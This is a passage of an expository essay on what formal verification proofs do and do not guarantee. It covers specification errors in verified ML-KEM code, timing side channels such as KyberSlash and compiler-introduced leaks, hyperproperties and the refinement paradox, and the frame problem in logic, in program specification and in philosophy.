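Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had evidently used it for both. With d = 1, the number 0 should expand to 0, but the specification gives 832. (Symbolic Software writes that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for the five values of d it lists. This is slightly too strong, since with d = 11 both formulas expand 0 to 0.)

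The specification of encryption also mistakenly added polynomials in two different representations without first converting one of them, like adding a length in feet to a length in metres. The Rust program handled both steps correctly. The remaining error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

No sound prover could have shown that the correct program meets the wrong specification, or that 4,095 fits into one bit. The errors went undetected because the prover had never checked the proofs that would have exposed them. Symbolic Software found that the default build settings made the prover accept the relevant modules without checking them, in one case because the module was on a list of slow ones. Nothing in the repository ever turned on full checking of the slow modules. But Cryspen's status file listed the modules as verified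 for correctness. Bhargavan had written that the company must verify every proposed change again before merging it. That is compatible with Symbolic Software's findings if the automatic check ran each time but skipped these modules.

Bhargavan claimed that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. The two specification errors do not strictly contradict this, since the Rust code was correct. But a module whose proof never ran has no certificate, and Cryspen's documentation should not have listed it as verified. Bhargavan wrote before Symbolic Software published these three errors. The latest version of Kobeissi's paper adds a fourth, a wrong specification of multiplication in the code for a signature standard, which undermines the proofs that take it as an axiom.

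The bugs that affected users were in unverified code. The two errors in the ML-KEM specification did not change what the library computed, but they would have mattered later if a programmer had rewritten the code and relied on the proof to catch mistakes. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

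### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, released proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern 239 entry points in the tests of OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each entry point is a small program that passes its input to some part of a library. Claude proved that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. These theorems are narrower than a proof that code is free of bugs, which is the need that Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens with.

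The proofs apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all their library code in one file and have a fixed amount of memory. They also assume a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

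Within those conditions, this is a large advance on fuzzing. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. If a program had to be fixed before the proof could succeed, the proof covers the fixed version, not the copies already installed on people's computers. It does not cover library functions that the test programs never call. It also does not generally cover wrong output. An image library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle would satisfy the theorem unless the test program contained an assertion about the picture.

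Most users also run a different binary from the one in the proof. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them dynamically against glibc (quoted in Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). A dynamically linked program loads shared library code when it starts, and glibc is the usual standard C library on Linux. Anthropic's proofs used musl, a simpler library. The glibc code is considerably harder to verify. musl's routine for comparing two strings compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, 4 of them jumps, while the version that glibc selected on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

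Leip's group has proved a theorem about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, although this program too is statically linked. The theorem assumes one particular processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It still holds if the program crashes or gets stuck while glibc is starting up. Its guarantee about how a run ends applies only to runs that reach the program's main function, much as Hoare's division theorem covers only runs that finish.

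Like seL4's extended proof, these proofs about compiled code remove the compiler from the trusted base. They also avoid the need for a separate model of the source code, which is easy to get wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several machines and uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In this benchmark, formal models written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real system.

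A proof about machine code still depends on a description of the machine and a statement of what the program should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, at the machine-code level. Their AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because Lean's kernel checks them. However, someone does need to read the trusted specifications and processor description on which the proof rests. These run to about 26,000 lines, roughly three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code.

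## Secrecy, timing and other side channels

A program can return the right answer every time and still reveal secret data through a side channel, which is a physical or timing effect of the computation, such as power consumption or running time.

### A password check that stops early

Suppose a device stores an eight-byte password, and a program compares it with a guess one byte at a time. The program returns "no" at the first byte that differs and "yes" if all eight match. Its specification requires "yes" exactly when the guess equals the password. The program meets this specification for every guess, and a prover could confirm that.

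A byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker who learns only "yes" or "no" may need 256^8 guesses, or about 18 billion billion, to find an eight-byte secret. Timing makes the search far shorter. A guess with the wrong first byte fails after one comparison, while a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer because it reaches the second. The attacker can try each value of the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the next byte, which takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses in total. Real timings are noisy, but even repeating every guess a million times would take only about two billion measurements. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early timing attack on passwords in the TENEX operating system.

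The usual repair, which *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) gives as a common example, is to compare every byte and answer only at the end. Like Dijkstra's two ways of comparing arrays, the two password checks give the same answers, so no specification about only inputs and outputs can accept one and reject the other. A time limit would not help either, because the leaky check is the faster of the two and leaks information through how its running time changes from one run to another.

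### Properties of one run and properties of many

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) made this distinction precise. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and a trace property is a set of permitted traces. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in that set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because one can judge each run separately.

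A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ∈ H. A hyperproperty can therefore constrain how runs relate to one another. For example, it can require that the mean response time over all runs be under a second, in which case whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

A run of a password check that stops after three comparisons does not violate secrecy by itself. With the same guess and a different stored password, however, the program might stop after six. It takes both runs to show that the number of comparisons depends on the stored password.

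The classic secrecy requirement is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer proposed. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, state it as a comparison of two runs. Take any run of a deterministic system, and a second run that executes only the public commands of the first, in the same order. The public outputs must be the same in both. For a program C that takes a public input p and a secret input s, the corresponding condition is that for every p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂,

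public output of C(p, s₁) = public output of C(p, s₂)

Even the repaired password check fails this condition, because a "no" reveals that the guess is wrong. The designer has to declare the answer public and require that observers learn nothing else. Programmers call this declassification. Somebody has to review each case, because a verifier will accept whatever the designer declares public.

Self-composition lets ordinary verifiers check many conditions on two runs of a program C. One runs C and then a copy, C′, with all variables renamed. A claim about two runs of C then becomes a claim about one run of C; C′, which Hoare's rules can handle. For secrecy, the claim is that if the public variables equal their copies at the start, they also do at the end. Clarkson and Schneider proved a more general result for safety hyperproperties, whose violations always show up in finitely many partial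 runs. If k runs are always enough to show a violation, one can check an ordinary property of k copies of the system. But some requirements have no such limit. Suppose a system can split a secret into any number of shares, and its runs must never, taken together, output all the shares of a split. Showing a violation may take as many runs as there are shares, and Clarkson and Schneider had no complete method for such cases.

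### The refinement paradox

Programmers often develop a program from its specification by refinement, replacing each version with a more definite one that allows no behaviour the previous version forbids. Refinement preserves every trace property, but not every hyperproperty. If all the permitted traces satisfy a trace property, so do the ones that remain after refinement.

The smallest example has a secret bit h and a visible bit v. The specification allows v to end up as either 0 or 1, whatever h is, so an observer who sees v and knows only the specification learns nothing about h. The program v := h copies the secret into the visible bit. Its output is always 0 or 1, so it refines the specification, and a verifier that checks refinement must accept it. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* discusses this problem as the "Refinement Paradox".

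The specification in this example is weak in *DafnyCert*'s sense because it permits more than one output. Unless a clause forbids it, a program can meet such a specification while choosing its output according to the secret. A route planner that may return any of several equally short routes could use that choice to reveal a user's stored home address one bit at a time, and every route it returned would still be correct.

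Refinement preserves some secrecy requirements but can break others. A requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same survives, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that differs. A requirement that every run have another run with a different secret that looks the same can break, because refinement may remove that other run. The specification in the example allows v = 1 whether h is 0 or 1, but the program v := h sets v to 1 only when h is 1, so an observer who sees 1 knows the secret.

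The stricter form would have rejected the original specification, since two of its runs can end with different values of v. That makes the stricter form safer but less convenient. Clarkson and Schneider point out that visible variation can be harmless, for instance when it comes from a scheduler that secrets cannot influence.

Morgan's remedy is a stricter kind of refinement that also preserves the observer's ignorance. Alongside h, the model tracks a set H, the "shadow", of all the values h could still have, given what the observer has seen. H still contains both 0 and 1 after a free choice of v, but only one value after v := h, so replacing the free choice with v := h is not a permitted refinement. The observer in Morgan's model remembers earlier values, so a program that sets v to h and then overwrites v with 0 still leaks the secret, even though the final value of v does not reveal it.

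Refinement can also introduce observable details that the specification did not mention. In one example, the specification describes characters on a screen and the implementation describes pixels. Somebody has to restate the secrecy condition in terms of pixels, and Lamport and Schneider, who give the example, warn that the natural translation may not be useful. A condition about the characters would permit an implementation that encodes a secret in slight variations of colour, as long as the characters stayed the same. Similarly, a condition about a program's answers permits the program to reveal a secret through its timing.

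### The constant-time condition

Cryptographers therefore choose a list of low-level events and require that secrets have no effect on them. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, set out the standard version. During a run, one records the address of every memory read, the address of every memory write, and the outcome of every conditional jump, which is the point where a program takes one of two paths. This record is the leakage trace. Writing L(C, p, s) for the leakage trace of program C on public input p and secret s, C is constant-time if for every p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂,

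L(C, p, s₁) = L(C, p, s₂)

This is noninterference with the leakage trace added to the public outputs. Jumps are on the list because they determine which instructions run. Addresses are on it because reading data is faster when a copy is already in the cache, a small store of recently used data, so an attacker who shares the cache may detect which addresses a program used. The first password check fails the condition because, for a fixed guess, the number of times it continues to the next byte depends on the password. The repaired check always reads all eight bytes at the same addresses, so it passes if it combines the results without a jump that depends on the secret.

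Despite its name, the constant-time condition is defined in terms of addresses and jump outcomes, not time. Its observation model omits the values read and written, how long each instruction takes, and the processor's power consumption. A constant-time program may take longer on a longer public message, and its speed may vary with whatever else the computer is doing.

Cryptographers define constant-time code in different ways. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual policy as covering only jumps and memory accesses. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the most common definition also forbids using secrets in arithmetic whose duration varies, such as division. Njungle and colleagues' tool instead sorts the executed instructions into thirteen classes and requires the count in each class to be the same for every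 secret it tries. A program that uses a secret byte to look up a table entry could pass this test, since every lookup may involve the same instructions, but it would fail the standard condition because the address depends on the secret. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly capture effects such as caching. Anyone who relies on a claim that code is constant-time therefore has to find out which events the claim covers.

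### KyberSlash

KyberSlash is a pair of timing flaws in Kyber, the key-exchange method that became the ML-KEM standard. The official reference code avoided secret-dependent jumps and memory addresses. It came with test programs but no formal proof of correctness or secrecy.

In Kyber, one party encrypts a random message under the other's public key, and both derive a shared key from it. The recipient's half of the procedure, decapsulation, uses the secret key to recover the message. Decryption first produces 256 noisy numbers t between 0 and 3,328, and the program turns each into one bit of the message:

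bit = ⌊(2t + 1,664) / 3,329⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The bit is 0 if t is near 0 or 3,329, and 1 if t is near the middle of the range. The programmers wrote this division with C's ordinary division operator. Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so the running time can depend on t, which depends on the secret key.

The compiler determines whether the running time depends on t. C specifies the result of a division but not the instructions that compute it. Because the divisor is a fixed number, compilers often replace the division with a multiplication, which is faster and, on most processors, takes the same time for all inputs. When Bernstein and colleagues compiled the code for ordinary PC processors, the compiler gcc made this replacement at every setting from -O0 to -O3. With -Os, which optimises for program size and is common on devices with little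 memory, gcc produced a division instruction. For one family of 32-bit processors, it produced divisions even when optimising for speed. A programmer who inspected the output of only one compiler setting could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the code was safe.

The first flaw, KyberSlash1, is in the division above. KyberSlash2 is in the code that compresses ciphertexts during encryption. When the sender runs this code, the resulting ciphertext is normally public, since the sender transmits it. The recipient runs the same code during decapsulation, which encrypts the recovered message again and compares the result with the received ciphertext to detect tampering. An attacker who has tampered with a ciphertext does not know what this second encryption produces, and learning something about it can reveal the secret key.

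The attack works on the same principle as the attack on the password check. The attacker sends ciphertexts constructed so that each decrypts to one of two messages, depending on one small number in the secret key. The two messages lead to different divisions and so to slightly different running times. The attacker repeats this until the timings determine the whole key.

Bernstein and colleagues exploited KyberSlash2 on a real Cortex-M4, a processor for small embedded devices, and recovered the key in 10 out of 10 attempts. Each attempt took about four minutes and 6,144 decapsulations, eight for each of the 768 numbers in the secret key. One decapsulation takes about 900,000 clock cycles on this chip, and a division by 3,329 takes 2 to 10. These runs were timed with the chip's own cycle counter. When a second device did the timing from outside, the attack again succeeded 10 times out of 10,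 in about 20 minutes and 24,576 decapsulations.

They exploited KyberSlash1 on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer with a Cortex-A7 processor, and again recovered the key 10 times out of 10, in roughly two to four hours. They set the program to give up after 1,835,008 decapsulations. On a Cortex-A55, a processor found in smartphones, their only attempt succeeded after 36,864,000 decapsulations. The danger from the same flaw therefore varies greatly with the processor.

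Bernstein and colleagues report that Bhargavan and two colleagues found the first flaw while writing a formally verified version of Kyber in Rust, and that the reference code was fixed on December 1, 2023. Bernstein found the flaw independently and announced it two weeks later. Bhargavan's team had translated their program into F*, a language for proofs in which each number has a type marking it as public or secret. F* as they used it has no division for secret numbers, so the type checker rejected the program as soon as they ran the checker.

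But the verifiers missed KyberSlash2 because they had labelled the ciphertexts inside the encryption function as public, and the checker correctly applied that wrong label. Two other researchers announced the flaw on December 30. Once the verifiers moved the label to the right place, the checker flagged the KyberSlash2 division too. Secrecy labels are part of the specification, so a mistake in them has the same effect as leaving out a clause.

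At least twelve libraries issued patches for KyberSlash, though Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether attackers could have exploited each library. They also extended Valgrind, a testing tool, to warn whenever a program divides secret data. In one run on the key-exchange methods in a public benchmark collection, it flagged 556 lines of source code in 139 implementations. A warning does not prove that an attack is possible, and like any testing tool, Valgrind checks only the compiled programs and paths it runs.

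### Compilers that undo constant-time code

Compilers can also add secret-dependent jumps to a program whose source code has none. The security company PQShield found a case in the same Kyber reference code, in a function that has to output a fixed constant if a secret bit is 1 and zero if it is 0. An if-statement would create a secret-dependent jump, so the programmers used a mask, a number whose binary digits are all 1s when the secret bit is 1 and all 0s otherwise. Combining the constant with the mask digit by digit, using logical AND, gives the constant or zero with the same instructions in both cases.

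At several common settings, versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler detected that the mask had only two possible values and replaced the arithmetic with a jump. The careful version and the naive one then compiled to the same machine code. PQShield's demonstration of the leak recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on a laptop. The developers fixed the reference code by moving the selection into a separate file, where Clang could not detect that the mask had only two values.

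Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how common such leaks are. They compiled up to eleven algorithms from each of eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang, at up to seven optimisation settings. This gave 44,604 experiments, of which 37,818 ran to completion. In each experiment, an emulator ran the compiled program with different secret keys while holding everything else fixed, including random numbers, so any difference in the jumps or memory addresses had to come from the key. The researchers tried to filter out leaks already present in the source code so that only those introduced by the compiler remained.

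Of the 5,716 programs that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one jump that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. Five of the eight libraries had leaks, including HACL*, whose developers had formally proved that its source code had no such leaks. The function at fault chooses between two values with a mask. For some processors, LLVM replaced the mask with a jump. For others, it computed the address of the chosen value and read only that value, so the address revealed the choice.

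These percentages do not measure how many programs an attacker could break, because some leaks reveal a single bit and some may reveal nothing useful. The percentages also depend on the mix of compilers and processors in the study, and leaks were more common on less popular processors. But the method could miss leaks, because it examined only a few runs of each program. It also did not look for instructions whose duration varies, so it would not have detected KyberSlash.

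Programmers cannot reliably avoid these leaks by writing the source differently. Schneider and colleagues found a mask pattern in one widely copied piece of code that survived every compiler they tried, but leaks appeared when they made harmless-looking changes to it, such as moving the selection into its own function. Newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks than older ones because they simplify code more aggressively. *Fun with flags* (2025) likewise notes that newer optimisations can undo most of the protective complexity in source code.

 

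These compilers all meet their own specifications. A compiler has to preserve a program's outputs, and a jump and a mask give the same outputs. The HACL* proof also remains valid, because it covers the source code. The secret leaks even though every component does what its specification requires, unlike in the Lean runtime bug, where a trusted component did something wrong. Cryspen acknowledges this gap by stating that it offers no proof of timing resistance for its compiled code.

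### Proving secrecy down to machine code

Defenders of verification can reply that secrecy is also a property that one can specify and prove, for compiled code as well as source code. One group adapted CompCert, the verified compiler, to preserve the constant-time condition. According to Conoly and colleagues, the group carried over the proofs for 17 of the compiler's 20 stages. Other researchers check the machine code directly, as with the version of ML-KEM in Jasmin, a language for writing cryptographic code close to machine instructions. Bernstein and colleagues recommend such techniques for stronger guarantees, and note that the Jasmin version never contained the KyberSlash divisions.

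Conoly and colleagues connect a proof about the source program to a proof about the compiler. In the simplest case, the compiler's theorem states that there is a function g such that, for every run,

leakage trace of the compiled program = g(leakage trace of the source program)

If the source program's trace is the same for two secrets, applying g gives the same result for both, so the compiled program is constant-time too. The compiler can still rearrange jumps and memory accesses as long as it does not introduce a new dependence on the secret.

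They also avoid comparing two runs explicitly. Suppose a program may leak a username u but not a passphrase s. They require a single function f such that the leakage trace equals f(u) in every run, whatever s is. If the condition allowed a different f for each passphrase, f could be the function that always returns s, and a program that leaked the passphrase would pass.

Source code leaves some choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put temporary data, and those addresses appear in the leakage trace. If a compiler chose them according to a secret, it would reproduce the refinement paradox, because every address would be permitted but the choice would reveal the secret. Conoly and colleagues' specifications can therefore state which information each choice may depend on. Their proofs, checked in Rocq (formerly Coq), cover core cryptographic routines from source code in a C-like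 language down to machine code for RISC-V processors. The trusted base includes the description of the machine code, but not the source language or the compiler. The theorems do not extend to the hardware.

Most users do not yet benefit from such proofs. Schneider and colleagues observe that specialised compilers support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM, which Linux distributions use to build their cryptographic libraries. Trail of Bits made a more modest proposal to LLVM's developers in *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*. It would add an instruction for choosing between two values, which the compiler must not turn into a jump. The changes were still under review when the company described them in *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025).

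### What the leakage trace leaves out

To prove that machine code is constant-time, the specification must include the absence of certain leaks. The proof covers only the events in the leakage trace, which omits some of the processor's effects.

One is speculative execution. When a processor reaches a jump whose outcome it does not yet know, it predicts the outcome and starts on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it read may stay in the cache. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading from it. After a wrong prediction, the processor may read a secret from beyond the table and use it to compute another address to read. The standard leakage trace records that the check failed and that the program read nothing, whatever the secret was. But the contents of the cache may now depend on the secret.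 Njungle and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that used small timing differences in hardware to extract data from protected memory.

The trace can also include the addresses that a processor might read after a wrong prediction. A program that satisfies the old condition can fail the new one. What the new condition requires depends on which kinds of prediction the model includes.

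Hertzbleed, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is harder to include in the model. Many processors adjust their clock speed according to their power use, which depends partly on the data. As Adjonyo and colleagues explain, the number of 1s in the binary form of the data can affect how far the processor slows down, and an attacker can measure the slowdown. Two runs may execute the same instructions at the same addresses in the same number of clock cycles, yet take different times because the cycles last longer in one run.

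Adding the number of 1s in every value to the leakage trace would make the condition nearly useless. Merely loading a secret key into the processor would violate it, because different keys contain different numbers of 1s. A practical defence has to change something else. It can split each secret into random pieces, so that no single value depends on it, or it can fix the processor's clock speed. With a fixed clock, the secrecy of the program depends on a setting of the machine that its proof does not check. Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions leak information directly to anyone with a sensor close enough, and Bernstein and colleagues write that protections against such attacks are continually being broken. (Inspectors can use similar measurements to look for malicious circuits in chips.)

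Measuring real running times avoids the need to list every possible cause of a leak. Adjonyo and colleagues applied two statistical timing tools and two tools that check the constant-time condition to 302 variants of 15 candidate digital signature methods. After reviewing a subset of the alerts by hand, they reported 26 issues to the developers, who had fixed five by the time of writing. The statistical tools can detect hardware effects that no leakage trace includes. However, by default they took 210,000 measurements on one machine, comparing keys that differed in a chosen bit, so they would miss a leak too small to show up in those measurements or one that occurs only on another processor.

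## The frame problem: saying what must not change

Even a program that leaks nothing can change data it should leave alone. Suppose a bank has a procedure, withdraw(a, k), that takes k dollars out of account a. Its postcondition is

new balance of a = old balance of a − k

Ann has $100, Ben has $500, and Ann withdraws $30. One implementation reduces Ann's balance to $70 and changes nothing else. Another reduces Ann's balance to $70 and also sets Ben's to $0. Both satisfy the postcondition, so a verifier with nothing else to check must accept both.

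A human reader assumes that Ben keeps the $500. A formal specification needs a frame condition, which states what a procedure must leave unchanged. Adding "every other balance stays the same" protects Ben but still allows the procedure to delete Ann's address or change the interest rate. A list of everything a withdrawal should not affect would be far longer than the description of the withdrawal.

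### Twenty actions and fifty facts

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. In one of their examples, a caller looks up a number in a telephone book and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that a conversation would follow, because their premises did not imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They had to add premises about what stays the same, a fix they found ad hoc.

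The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example. A red object is in the house. One axiom gives the object's colour after somebody paints it, and another gives its position after somebody moves it. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The two axioms imply that it is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that moving it changed its colour. Fixing this takes two more axioms, which logicians call frame axioms. One states that moving an object does not change its colour, and the other that painting it does not change its position.

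Most actions leave most facts alone, so the number of frame axioms is almost the number of actions times the number of facts. With 20 actions and 50 facts that can change, there are 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, 960 of those pairs need a frame axiom. Each new action adds 48 more, and it is easy to forget one.

### Defaults and the Yale shooting problem

The common sense law of inertia is a default rule meant to replace all these axioms. Under this rule, a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. Classical logic cannot express the rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, while a default has to give way when there is an exception, such as when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. McCarthy and others therefore developed logics in which new premises can overturn old conclusions. One early approach was to consider only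 the courses of events that involve as little change as possible.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, published a counterexample to this approach. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred, which kills him if the gun is loaded. We expect two changes: the gun becomes loaded, and later Fred dies. But the gun could also become loaded and then, for no stated reason, become unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survives. That is also two changes. Since neither sequence involves less change, the logic does not entail that Fred dies.

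The example was damaging because it was ordinary. Nothing in the story unloads the gun, but the rule counted changes without requiring each to have a cause. Erik Sandewall repaired the rule by minimising permissions to change instead. Each action allows change only in the facts it can affect, and all other facts stay fixed. Waiting doesn't allow the gun to become unloaded, so it stays loaded and Fred dies.

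### One axiom per fact

In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to get the same results in classical logic. For each fact F, the designer lists every action that can make F true and every action that can make F false, and assumes that both lists are complete. One formula, called a successor state axiom, then covers all 20 actions:

F is true after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F was true before and a does not make F false

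Fifty facts need 50 of these axioms. The designer adds 20 more stating when each action is possible, and a routine set stating that actions with different names are different. In the Yale story, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading, or if the gun was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting is not listed as an action that unloads the gun, so a loaded gun stays loaded after waiting.

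The same method works for quantities. The balance of an account c after an action is

- the old balance minus k, if the action was withdraw(c, k)
- the old balance plus k, if the action was deposit(c, k)
- the old balance, in every other case

Ann's withdrawal falls under the third case for Ben's account, so Ben still has $500. The axioms get longer when more actions affect a fact, but nobody has to write anything about the actions that don't.

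All of this depends on the lists being complete. If the bank introduces a monthly fee and the designer forgets to add it to the axiom, one can prove that charging the fee leaves every balance unchanged.

### Indirect effects and forgotten conditions

Even a designer who has solved the frame problem faces two related problems. One is the ramification problem, which is how to account for indirect effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves too. In the bank, a withdrawal may take Ann's balance below a minimum and trigger a fee.

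A frame condition can also be too strong if it ignores indirect effects. Suppose the bank stores its total deposits, and its specification requires the stored total to equal the sum of all the balances. If the specification also requires that a withdrawal change nothing except Ann's balance, no implementation can satisfy both requirements, because withdrawing $30 has to reduce the total by $30. The designer has to include the total among the things that may change.

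The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy and Hayes listed reasons why their telephone call might fail. Somebody may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, or the system may be out of order. They noted that one can always think of more. A cash withdrawal can fail because a court has frozen the account or the machine has run out of notes. Program specifications put such conditions into the precondition or into assumptions about the environment. If the designer's model of the machine cannot represent an empty cash drawer, a prover will accept a procedure that deducts $30 from Ann's account and pays out nothing.

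### Modifies clauses

Programmers also ran into the frame problem when writing specifications. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *And Nothing Else Changes*, argued that specifications with preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to maintain because they have no concise way to express that a procedure changes only what it has to. They adapted a solution from artificial intelligence that is closely related to Reiter's axioms. For each piece of data, the specification states which procedures can have changed it and under what circumstances. For instance, if Ben's balance has changed, somebody must have called the deposit or withdrawal procedure on his account. Writing these statements also helps the designer notice effects that the original specification left out.

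Many verification languages instead use a modifies clause, which lists what a procedure may change. In Dafny, the clause "modifies a" lets withdraw(a, k) change the account object a but no other object that already exists. Dafny then rejects the version that empties Ben's account, reporting an error at the line that sets Ben's balance to 0. A procedure with no modifies clause may not change any existing object, so forgetting the clause makes Dafny reject a correct program rather than accept a harmful one.

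The permission can still be too broad. `modifies a` covers every field of Ann's account, so a withdrawal that also deletes Ann's address would pass verification unless the postcondition forbids it. In Dafny, the designer can restrict the permission to the balance field, so that the verifier rejects such a withdrawal.

### The frame rule

Modifies clauses become awkward when a program can have two names for the same thing. If x and y both name accounts and the program withdraws money from x, y's balance stays the same only if x and y are different accounts. With 100 account names there are 4,950 pairs, and a proof in ordinary logic may need to show that the names in each pair refer to different accounts.

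Separation logic avoids this. *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, 2001) sets out a version with a connective ∗, pronounced "and separately". P ∗ R is true if the memory can be divided into two non-overlapping parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. The formula ann ↦ 100 describes a piece of memory that consists of a single cell, at address ann, containing 100. So ann ↦ 100 ∗ ben ↦ 500 already implies that Ann's and Ben's balances are in different cells.

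The frame rule allows anyone who has proved

{P} C {Q}

to conclude

{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

for any R, as long as C does not assign a new value to a variable that R mentions. For the bank, the programmer proves only

{ann ↦ 100} withdraw(ann, 30) {ann ↦ 70}

and the rule gives

{ann ↦ 100 ∗ ben ↦ 500} withdraw(ann, 30) {ann ↦ 70 ∗ ben ↦ 500}

Here R is ben ↦ 500, but it could as well describe a million other accounts.

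The rule is valid because the braces have a stricter meaning than in Hoare's notation. A program satisfies {P} C {Q} only if it never touches memory outside the part that P describes, apart from memory it allocates while running. The implementation that empties Ben's account writes to a cell that ann ↦ 100 does not describe, so it fails even the short specification, which does not mention Ben.

This also means a verifier can check each procedure separately and combine the results. Engineers at Facebook later applied automated tools based on this idea to codebases of tens of millions of lines.

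### State outside the model

The frame rule and modifies clauses protect only the state that the model represents. If withdraw(ann, 30) also emails Ben's bank statement to a stranger through a system call that the model treats as having no effect, a verifier using either method will accept it. The designer can add the outbox to the model and require that it stay unchanged, but only if they think to include it.

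These methods work well for computer memory because it has a complete list of cells, so "everything else" has an exact meaning. No such list exists for a kitchen or a police department.

### The philosophers' frame problem

Philosophers took up the problem in this wider form. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world could keep them roughly accurate as it acts. He later illustrated the difficulty with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when this robot has just finished proving that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to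 ignore irrelevant consequences, is still identifying thousands of them to ignore when its own bomb explodes.

The third robot has to know what is relevant before it can ignore the rest. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He held that there is no limit, in advance, on which facts could matter. McDermott described a practical policy, which most programs of this kind follow in some form, of updating the facts that an action is known to affect and leaving the others alone. Under this policy, the robot with the teacup would update the position of the cup but could easily be wrong about the spoon.

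Scholars disagree about whether the logical solutions answer this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, writes that philosophers' objections to computational models of the mind are "merely superficially related" to the technical problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* also separates the technical problem from the philosophical one. Dennett, however, admitted borrowing the term but insisted that artificial intelligence had uncovered a deep problem that generations of philosophers had missed.

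Defenders of the computational approach can reply, as McDermott did, that people also overlook consequences. A robot that considers a limited set of consequences and sometimes makes mistakes would be no worse off than a person. Fodor answered that this does not explain where to set the limit. Hubert Dreyfus added that rules for relevance would not help, because relevance depends on context, and recognising the context requires already having picked out its relevant features.

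Given a complete list of what can change each fact, Reiter's axioms determine what stays the same. The philosophers ask a broader question, how anyone could compile that list, and the logical solutions do not settle it. A person writing a specification for a withdrawal procedure needs answers to both questions.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, which is an astronomical number of changes. Logicians can describe this effect in one short formula, so it is no obstacle to the technical solutions. But it shows that "nothing else changes" has no definite meaning until somebody has decided which properties count. In verification, the observation model specifies those properties.

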